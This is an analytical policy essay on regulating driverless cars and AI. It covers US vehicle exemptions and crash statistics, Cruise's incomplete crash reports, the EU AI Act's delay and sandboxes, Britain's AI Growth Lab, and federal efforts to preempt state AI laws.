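About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. When a House subcommittee debated driverless cars in February 2026, its chairman, Gus Bilirakis, called them "a tool to save lives by reducing human error", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blamed the delay on an industry that profits from crashes. Some opponents may well have a financial motive, but that isn't evidence of whether the cars are safe. How often people make mistakes isn't evidence of that either, because software can make mistakes that people don't.

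Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND made a more careful version of the argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. This is a good reason not to demand near-perfection, but it assumes that the cars really are 10 percent safer when they arrive, which somebody has to establish first.

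The evidence that Waymo's driverless cars are safer than human drivers is now strong. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo employees (Kusano et al., *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. It also had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, but there were so few that the confidence interval ran from 39 to 99 percent. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, so the injury benchmark includes an estimate of unreported crashes. Underreporting is a much smaller problem for serious crashes, and it seems unlikely to explain such large differences.

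There is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safe, so Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety overstated her case when she told Axios that "there's no evidence yet that they're safe". But companies use different software and sensors, so Waymo's record is weak evidence of how safely Zoox's vehicles drive. It is also weak evidence about the exemptions, because Waymo compiled it with cars that had steering wheels, pedals and mirrors and already met the federal standards. Most driverless crash data also comes from cars like these.

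Deaths are too rare to show soon whether driverless vehicles are safer. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Even with no deaths, a company would need about 250 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower than this. If each robotaxi drove 50,000 miles a year, Zoox's 105 existing vehicles would take almost 48 years to cover that distance, while a full fleet of 5,000 would take one. This is a reasonable argument for letting fleets grow, but also for relying on data about injuries and less serious crashes in the meantime.

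By the same arithmetic, the present exemptions can prevent few road deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the 250 million miles that 5,000 robotaxis might drive in a year. A fleet that never caused a death would therefore save about three lives a year, and probably fewer, because robotaxis mostly drive at city speeds. Some of those lives could be saved without an exemption, since a company could install the same software in a car with a steering wheel. Delaying an exemption leads to more deaths only if the unusual design would increase driverless travel, perhaps because it is cheaper or passengers like it better. The argument is stronger against the cap, since a much larger fleet could save many more people.

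### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. A human driver in the robotaxi's place might also have hit her, but would probably have known not to drive on.

Cruise staff briefed regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff planned to play the full video without explaining it, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24.

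Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports.

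The robotaxi in the crash was a Chevrolet Bolt with a steering wheel, so it wasn't operating under a federal exemption. But NHTSA was considering the Origin petition at the time and had to get much of its information about the driving system from Cruise. A regulator that replaces a fixed rule with adjustable conditions needs to know what goes wrong, and the company usually holds the video and sensor logs. If Zoox left something similar out of a report, NHTSA might let the company expand its operations when the agency should be restricting them.

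False reports would also distort the crash comparisons. Kusano and colleagues counted Waymo's crashes using the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. There is no sign that Waymo hid any, but a less honest company could make its cars look safer by reporting fewer crashes.

GM had spent billions of dollars on Cruise, so fines of this size were unlikely to deter it much. Losing the California permits stopped the business. NHTSA can likewise end an exemption if the company obtained it with false or misleading information, and a dishonest crash report after approval could justify ending it in the public interest. The threat of losing an exemption is probably a better deterrent than a fine, if someone outside the company can discover the truth.

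### Raising the cap, or removing the need for it

In February 2026 Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026*. According to the bill-tracking sites Congress Docket and PolicyRisk, it would have raised the exemption cap from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year. PolicyRisk also says that exemptions could have lasted five years, and that a complete application would have counted as approved if NHTSA had not decided on it within a year.

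A manufacturer could then have put 450,000 exempt vehicles on the road under one exemption, 90 times the present maximum. If each vehicle traveled 50,000 miles a year, human drivers covering the same distance would cause about 270 deaths a year, so the possible benefit is substantial. But a serious fault could also affect 90 times as many cars. Approving applications automatically when NHTSA misses its deadline would be a poor way to take that risk, because the agency would be most likely to miss the deadline on the applications it found hardest. A cap that rose as a company's injury record improved would achieve more of the benefit at less risk.

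The proposal appears to have been dropped. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), dated May 19, lists no section on exemptions in its contents. The committee approved the bill two days later, by 48 votes to 1 according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*.

A separate bill, Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would make the cap largely irrelevant. Federal standards could no longer require manual controls in a fully driverless vehicle if passengers had a way to make it stop safely and get out. Instead of using the exemption process, each manufacturer would have to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument with evidence that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case would at least address the driving itself, which the existing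 standards don't. But the manufacturer would certify its own safety case and give it to NHTSA only on request.

The bill would require manufacturers to report every quarter how many miles their systems drove, which would let outsiders calculate crash rates, but this duty would expire after five years. Manufacturers would have at least 30 days to report a serious crash. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety about an earlier draft, objected that it required less extensive crash reporting than NHTSA already did and let companies hide the details, which is a serious weakness after the Cruise case. A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against it. In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still thought it was unclear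 whether the full committee would agree on a broader driverless-vehicle law, or whether the Senate would take one up before the term ended.

NHTSA is moving in the same direction without Congress. Along with the Zoox decision, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a rule that lets the agency extend exemptions to vehicles built before approval, so a company can use its demonstration fleet commercially. The agency is also rewriting the standards. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* covers one proposal, and NHTSA expects that companies may no longer need individual exemptions once the revisions are complete. Tesla has not applied for an exemption for its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and is counting on not needing one.

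Rewriting the existing standards too soon could leave a gap in federal oversight. NHTSA has begun work on the first performance standards for automated driving, but the research will take three years, and the agency must then write the rules. If it removes the requirement for manual controls before then, companies like Zoox will no longer need its approval or have to accept its operating conditions, and there will be no federal standard for how well their cars drive.

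## Delay and supervised testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, then postponed much of it in July 2026, less than a week before the main duties were due to start. No company had to apply for the delay or show that its product was safe. Supporters argued that compliance was expensive and that the technical standards companies needed did not yet exist. The Act also requires every member country to set up a sandbox for supervised testing. Participating firms get advice and some protection from fines, whereas Utah's agreements let firms depart from the rules themselves.

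### What the Act requires

The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or scoring loan applicants. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts.

The company that builds a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the company must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that it meets the requirements. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, explains that the Act takes this method from product-safety law, in which no public authority has to approve the product first. For most of the listed uses, the company does the assessment itself.

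Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers must document these models, share information about them with companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

### How companies got a delay

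In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause in the Act's rules on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The next day a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. But the pressure continued, some of it from Washington. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, called for a pause in the rules on high-risk systems until their drawbacks were better understood.

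The Commission changed course on November 19, 2025, when it proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU technology laws. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start once the Commission confirmed that standards and other help were available, or on fixed backstop dates at the latest. Parliament and the member governments dropped the confirmation step and kept the fixed dates, so companies know when the duties begin.

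The European Parliament approved the AI amendments in June 2026. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), describes them as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on June 29. The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

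The table compares the dates in the original Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, with those in the omnibus that amended it, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans on the most harmful uses | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content so that machines can detect it | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; December 2, 2026 for those already on the market |
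| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| At least one working sandbox per country | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes realistic sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | December 2, 2026 |

The companies got a delay of 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for regulated products, rather than the two years they wanted. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the omnibus did not defer duties that already applied, so the companies got no delay for general-purpose models. The developers of the most capable models therefore gained little directly, though they benefit if their customers can sell high-risk products for longer without the extra checks.

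The omnibus also permanently weakened or moved some duties. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. AI in machinery now falls mainly under the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add matching safety requirements to that law by August 2028.

For AI in most other regulated products, the Commission can limit a requirement of the Act where the law covering the product protects people at least as well. This relief is sensible, and its test is much stricter than the one in Cruz's SANDBOX Act.

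### When a delay becomes permanent

The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. The original Act had a similar exception, but the omnibus moved the cut-off along with the deadline. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can now remain exempt from the duties indefinitely, while under the old timetable it would have had to comply from the start.

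According to the omnibus's explanatory notes, one sale before the cut-off exempts every later copy of the same type and model. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

AI products change often, so many will probably lose this protection within a few years. But companies and regulators can argue over which changes are significant. The exception also gives a company a reason to rush out a product before December 2027 and then put off a redesign that would make it safer.

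### Do the costs justify waiting?

In *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, Mills (2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. Researchers working for the Commission in 2021 estimated a cost in the same range, about €29,300 a year, for a hypothetical product that cost €170,000 to develop. That is 17 percent of the development cost, which would hurt a start-up with one product but make little difference to a large bank.

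The 2021 figure is a weak guide to what companies will pay. The researchers made it before the Commission proposed the Act, and they modelled an average product rather than auditing real ones. A cost per system also doesn't show fixed costs. They estimated that a company without a quality management system might spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up, a burden that falls hardest on small firms. But a careful company would do some of this testing and documentation without any law, so not all of the cost is due to the Act.

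Even accurate figures would be little help in deciding when the duties should apply. Mills notes that the later deadline gives companies more time without making compliance any cheaper. If compliance costs €29,300 a year per system, a company that delays it for 16 months saves about €39,000 per system, and people go without the protection for that time. If the duties cost more than they are worth, lawmakers should reduce them, because they will be just as excessive in 2027.

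Missing standards are a much better reason for delay. A harmonised standard turns a vague legal requirement, such as adequate accuracy, into technical steps, and regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the law. Companies can comply without a standard, but they have to work out for themselves what will satisfy a regulator, and may have to redo that work when the standard appears.

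The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Many governments were also late setting up the authorities that will enforce the Act. The omnibus gives both delays as reasons for the new dates and warns of a "significant increase in implementation costs" under the old ones, but gives no figure.

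The companies had a fair complaint, but the EU could have dealt with it in other ways. Ahern notes that the Commission could have written its own "common specifications" to fill the gap, although by mid-2025 it had little time left. The EU could also have kept the original date for duties that don't depend much on a technical standard, such as registering a system in its public database.

Industry bodies lead the work on standards, and companies benefit when late standards delay their legal duties. That doesn't mean anyone stalled on purpose, since writing technical rules about fundamental rights is hard. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. If most are still missing in late 2027, companies will be able to make the same case for another delay.

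### The replies to the delay

More than 50 civil society groups and experts urged the Commission in July 2025 not to delay the Act, and in November a coalition of 127 groups and trade unions asked it to halt the whole digital omnibus. They saw the package as a retreat from hard-won rights under pressure from industry. Their main point about the AI Act was that companies already use AI to decide who gets jobs, loans or benefits, and a delay would make the people they reject wait longer for protection.

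Other laws cover part of this gap. For example, if a fully automated model rejects someone's credit application, that person can already demand a meaningful explanation under the EU's data protection law. But they have to learn that a model was involved and then complain. The high-risk duties would require the company to look for bias before selling the model, which would also help people who never find out why they were rejected.

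Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, argue more broadly that good regulation helps innovation by giving companies legal certainty and customers a reason to trust them. Two of the four authors work for companies in the Adevinta group, which runs online classified-ad sites, so the argument comes partly from within industry. Eguiluz and colleagues also warn that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, it may be too entrenched to change easily. The exception for systems already on the market makes this warning more relevant.

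Their historical evidence is mixed. They point out that a flight in the United States or Canada had a one in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash in 1959, while a flight in the United States or the EU now has a chance of about one in 29 million. Aviation shows that an industry can thrive under strict rules, but engines, navigation and training also improved, so the figures can't show how much of the gain in safety came from regulation.

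They also cite SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, and link it to the fall of the Dutch government. The government resigned over a different scandal, about childcare benefits. A court stopped SyRI in 2020 under human rights law, years before the AI Act existed, which suggests that existing law can work, though slowly.

Companies that had already prepared have a more concrete grievance. They paid for lawyers, testing and documentation after the Commission had insisted that there would be no pause, while competitors who ignored the deadline saved the money. The preparation isn't wasted, because the duties are still coming. But the next time the EU sets a deadline, companies will reasonably wonder whether to wait, and this loss of credibility may be the most lasting harm from the delay.

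Some critics of the Act were also unhappy with the omnibus. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus delayed the rules without fixing them, making changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo is right that a delay can't repair a bad rule, but the changes for machinery and other regulated products are more than cosmetic.

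### What a company gets from an EU sandbox

The EU's sandboxes are open to companies that want to test an AI system before selling it. A company agrees on a plan with the national regulator, which advises it on the Act's requirements and supervises the tests, which may include a trial with real users. Small firms get priority, and Buscemi and colleagues note that the core service is free for them. The regulator can suspend or end the tests if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce.

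At the end of the sandbox, the company receives a report on what it did and learned. Other authorities must take this report into account to speed up the conformity assessment, but the report doesn't certify that the system complies. Ahern thinks the lack of certification may put companies off, because following a harmonised standard earns them a presumption of compliance. But granting the same presumption to every company that completes a sandbox would be risky, because a short test may miss serious problems and customers may take the presumption as a guarantee.

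If a company follows its plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, regulators can't fine it for breaking the AI Act during the test. The same protection can extend to other laws, such as data protection law, but only if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the test and gave guidance.

Buscemi and colleagues think the regulator can also temporarily relax some of the Act's duties. Ahern thinks it can't. Ahern's reading seems better, because protection from fines would be largely unnecessary if the duties did not apply. The practical difference may be small, since sandbox tests normally happen before a system goes on sale.

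Consumer, equality, product-safety and data protection laws continue to apply to companies in the sandbox. The authorities that enforce these laws should use any discretion they have to support innovation, but they can still act against those companies.

The company also stays liable for damage that its tests cause to other people. If a bank tests a credit model on real applicants and unlawfully rejects some of them, those applicants can still sue, even if the regulator approved the test plan. Ahern worries that this liability will deter companies and suggests compulsory insurance. That would be better than immunity, because an injured person would still be compensated and the company would know its costs in advance.

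When Ahern surveyed EU countries in June 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running under the Act. Five countries were actively preparing one, four had announced their intentions and 16 had published no detailed plans. Her count omits Greece. More sandboxes have probably opened since, but the omnibus gave governments another year, so a country without one is not yet breaking the law.

Spain received 44 applications for its first round of supervised testing and chose 12 projects, including a credit-risk tool, a system for checking job applications and an early-warning system for crowds. It plans to publish technical guides based on the tests, and these could help far more companies than the 12 taking part.

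The omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office open an EU-wide sandbox. It would cover many products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Frontier developers could use it for their chatbots, but small and mid-sized firms would have priority.

But the delay has made all these sandboxes less attractive. A company that spends 2027 in a sandbox and launches in 2028 will face the full high-risk duties, while a rival that skips the sandbox and launches in November 2027 may avoid them. Companies also hesitate to show a regulator their trade secrets or mistakes. Ahern reports anecdotal evidence that larger firms may prefer to rely on their own lawyers and testing.

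### Guiding companies or relaxing rules

Ahern separates sandboxes that relax rules from those that help companies follow them. She argues that relaxing rules makes sense when regulators are still designing a new system, as in some European energy experiments. The AI Act is already a law written specifically for AI, so companies mostly need help applying it. Eguiluz and colleagues go further and describe the EU's sandboxes as "not deregulated zones".

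The Act avoids several problems with American waivers. No official decides which company may ignore a rule, competitors remain under the same law, and customers keep their protection during the test. The studies of Britain's financial sandbox also do not rule out that advice produced most of the benefit.

However, regulators can't learn from this kind of sandbox whether a rule is necessary, because every participant is preparing to follow it. If Spain's tests show that a documentation duty takes six months of work, officials still won't know what would happen without the duty. To find out, they would have to exempt some companies and compare them with the rest. Programmes that relax rules could make this comparison, but few do, as Utah's pilots show.

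Up to 27 national regulators may interpret the same law when they advise companies, so a company can seek out the most lenient one. Good advice also takes a lot of staff time. Ahern cites the World Bank's finding that regulators' general help desks can assist many more small firms than a sandbox can, and often sooner.

### Britain's AI Growth Lab

The UK has left the EU and has no general AI law, and its government wants a sandbox that relaxes rules. Its technology department (DSIT) consulted on an "AI Growth Lab" from October 2025 to January 2026. BCS (2026), the professional body for computing, responded to the proposal, which the department described as a supervised and time-limited space to "modify or disapply certain regulatory requirements". DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* proposed that the lab cover the areas of regulation that the UK government controls across the whole country.

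The familiar argument for the AI Growth Lab is that old rules block useful products. *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (2025), by IFOW, a research institute on the future of work, describes targeted changes to rules under safeguards and careful monitoring. The minister Kanishka Narayan said in a parliamentary answer in June 2026 that the Lab would allow "evidence-led regulatory reform" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Such reform is the main advantage of relaxing rules, though it depends on the government collecting good evidence.

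Much of the design was still undecided. *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment*, by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, lists questions the government asked, including which rules should be off-limits and how to make changes permanent after a successful pilot. A quick route to permanent change would carry the same risk as the fast track to repeal in Cruz's bill.

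In a House of Lords debate that March, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026), Earl Russell asked whether safety duties would be among the rules that the Lab could never modify. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that there would be safeguards. A fixed list of such rules in the law would give stronger protection, since a future minister could weaken safeguards that exist only as policy.

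The government can't waive most statutory rules without new powers from Parliament. Westminster Brief's *AI growth lab* reports that in the same debate, the government said it intended to introduce legislation, and another peer pointed out that the Lab would need an act of Parliament.

The government went ahead with a more limited version in June 2026, starting with legal services. *The UK's AI Growth Lab*, by the law firm Howard Kennedy, says that firms test tools alongside regulators and that the Ministry of Justice leads the work. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, describes the Lab's guidance as advisory and gives autumn 2026 as the government's target for sandbox legislation, but warns that such bills tend to run late. Until Parliament passes one, the Lab can help British companies understand the rules, much as the EU's sandboxes do, but it can't exempt them from those rules.

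## Attempts to bar states from regulating AI

Like Britain, the United States has no general AI law, so most of its AI-specific rules come from the states. If Congress barred states from regulating AI without replacing their laws, developers would escape most of those rules at once. Since 2025, AI companies and the Trump administration have sought several versions of such a bar. Supporters argue that companies can't work under fifty sets of rules and that regulation would let China take the lead in AI.

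### OpenAI's offer to the White House

OpenAI's vice president for global affairs sent the company's proposal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on March 13, 2025 (Lehane 2025). Under the proposal, AI companies would join a voluntary partnership with the federal government and keep officials informed about their models' capabilities and possible dangers. The government would share classified threat information, make it easier for the companies to win federal contracts, and give them relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year.

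This trade favours the companies. They could decide how much to cooperate, because taking part would be "purely voluntary and optional", while the states would lose the power to make binding law. Lehane didn't say whether a company that stopped cooperating would lose its protection. He also wrote that developers should follow common-sense technical standards and be "held accountable when they don't", but he proposed no federal rule to enforce this.

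The figure of 781 bills overstates the problem, since most state bills never become law. The one example Lehane gave was California's SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it six months earlier.

TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* reports that Google, like OpenAI, wanted federal policy to override state AI laws. The White House couldn't give them this, because preempting state law takes an act of Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote.

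### What California and New York require

In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, California's milder successor to SB 1047, and it took effect the following January. The law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

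New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version legislators passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
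|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Company size for the main duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

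Both laws mostly require companies to write and publish a safety plan, follow it, and report what goes wrong. Neither requires state approval before a model is released or lets members of the public sue over violations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the state measures that have passed as modest and largely in line with what the industry already does voluntarily.

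The thresholds address the common complaint that state rules crush start-ups. A start-up with $20 million in revenue has few duties under SB 53 even if it trains a frontier model, and none if its models fall below the computing threshold. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory that sells little could build a very capable model and avoid the main duties. As training methods improve, a dangerous model may also need fewer than 10²⁶ operations and so fall below the computing threshold. SB 53 provides for regular review of its definitions, which an essay in the legal publication Lawfare praises as an exception among state AI laws.

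If these laws disappeared without a replacement, most large developers would probably still publish safety plans. But a company that quietly weakened its plan or did not disclose an incident would no longer be breaking a law written to prevent that. When Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its reports, it broke a reporting rule, and prosecutors could act on it.

### The ten-year moratorium

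The first serious attempt at preemption was a budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, not just laws on frontier models. States could still have enforced laws that applied equally to other technologies. The bill would have imposed no federal safety duties on AI developers in exchange.

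The Senate could pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but only if each provision affected federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants, so that states would have to suspend their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new money. He then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. It exempted laws on subjects such as child safety, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn decided that the exemptions wouldn't protect the laws she cared about and abandoned the deal.

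On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates how many senators opposed preemption, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he knew he had lost. Still, a moratorium was hard to design, because a ban broad enough to please the industry also displaced state laws that Republicans liked, and each exception made the ban less useful to companies.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium. They objected mainly that the bill would remove existing protections before anyone had written new ones, since states had acted on problems such as AI-generated sexual images while Congress had not.

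Anthropic opposed the moratorium too, although it was one of the companies that would have been freed from state rules. In a *New York Times* op-ed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" for such a fast-changing technology and proposed a federal transparency standard that could then replace state laws. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53. It had commercial reasons to, since it already published a safety framework and the law would require something similar of its competitors. That doesn't make its argument wrong, and its support is decent evidence that a frontier developer can operate under the law.

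### An executive order against state laws

Republicans next tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions opposed the measure, and that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called it "controversial".

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order could not cancel state AI laws, so it aimed to discourage states from keeping them. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states whose AI laws the department considered unlawful, for example because they interfered with interstate commerce. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome state laws and deny those states some of the money left over from a $42 billion broadband programme. Trump's advisers were to draft a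 national law to replace the state laws, except those on child safety and a few other subjects.

The best-known court case ended without a ruling on these arguments. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's SB-205, a law on AI discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one the next month. The lawsuit may have sped up the change, but legislators had already postponed SB-205 once and had been debating how to soften it since 2024.

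A lawsuit against SB 53 would be harder to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the farms it affected were in other states. A state law can therefore change how a national industry works without violating the Constitution, at least if it treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike.

The threat to broadband money is also legally doubtful. Congress created the programme to extend internet access, and courts generally expect conditions on federal grants to be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the money. The threat didn't stop the states that were writing frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that December, and Illinois legislators passed their own frontier bill in 2026. It might have more effect on a poorer state where many homes are still offline.

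The White House also directly pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The pressure came while Utah was granting temporary exemptions from its own rules.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a different kind of proposal, a discussion draft titled the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but it would also have imposed federal duties on the largest developers.

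Some of these duties go well beyond California's. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire a federally licensed auditor. Every six months the auditor would check whether the company was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The company would have to give the auditor access to its records, staff and systems, and could face fines of $1 million a day for refusing. States would lose the power to write these rules, but their attorneys general could choose to receive the audit reports and could sue over violations.

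Under the draft, states could still regulate how companies release and use AI, and people could still bring ordinary negligence lawsuits. DLA Piper's *US Federal*, a law firm's analysis, gives companion chatbots as an example of something states could still regulate, but concludes that the draft could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call reports that Trahan's office described those laws as "federalized".

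This is a much better bargain for the public than the moratorium, but the bar on state laws is broader than the federal duties. The bar covers the development of any AI model, whereas the duties cover only companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $50 million in revenue, and only the largest of these would be audited. Other companies would be free of state rules on development without facing federal ones. For instance, Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft's closest substitute is a pilot programme to design a documentation template, which developers would not have to use.

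The timing has a similar flaw. State laws would lose their force as soon as the draft became law, but companies would have a year to hire their first auditor. The audit requirement and the bar on state laws would expire together after three years, so companies would get three years of relief from state laws in return for about two years of audits.

Auditors would also have to apply an odd test, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk". The draft defines this as a foreseeable risk that the model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage in certain ways. A company that expects enormous benefits from its model could therefore pass the test despite a substantial chance of disaster. Cruz's SANDBOX Act also weighs benefits against risks, but with far less at stake.

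American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions where development ends and deployment begins. The draft counts a company's decision about whether a model is safe enough to release as development, but leaves states free to regulate the release itself. If a state required a developer to publish its safety test results on the day it launches a model, a court could reasonably treat the law as regulating either development or deployment, because the company runs the tests before release and publishes the results at release. Companies that wanted certainty would face several years of litigation.

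Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft would turn today's minimum for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework anyone had proposed, but judged it worse than nothing because its preemption was so sweeping. That judgment seems fair if states are likely to pass stronger laws within three years. If they would only have copied SB 53, the federal audits are probably worth more than what the states would lose.

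The industry was also unhappy with the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* lists business, civil society and labour groups among its opponents, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies.

The sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin says the bill ties coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development. A spending test would cover well-funded laboratories with few sales, which a revenue test misses.

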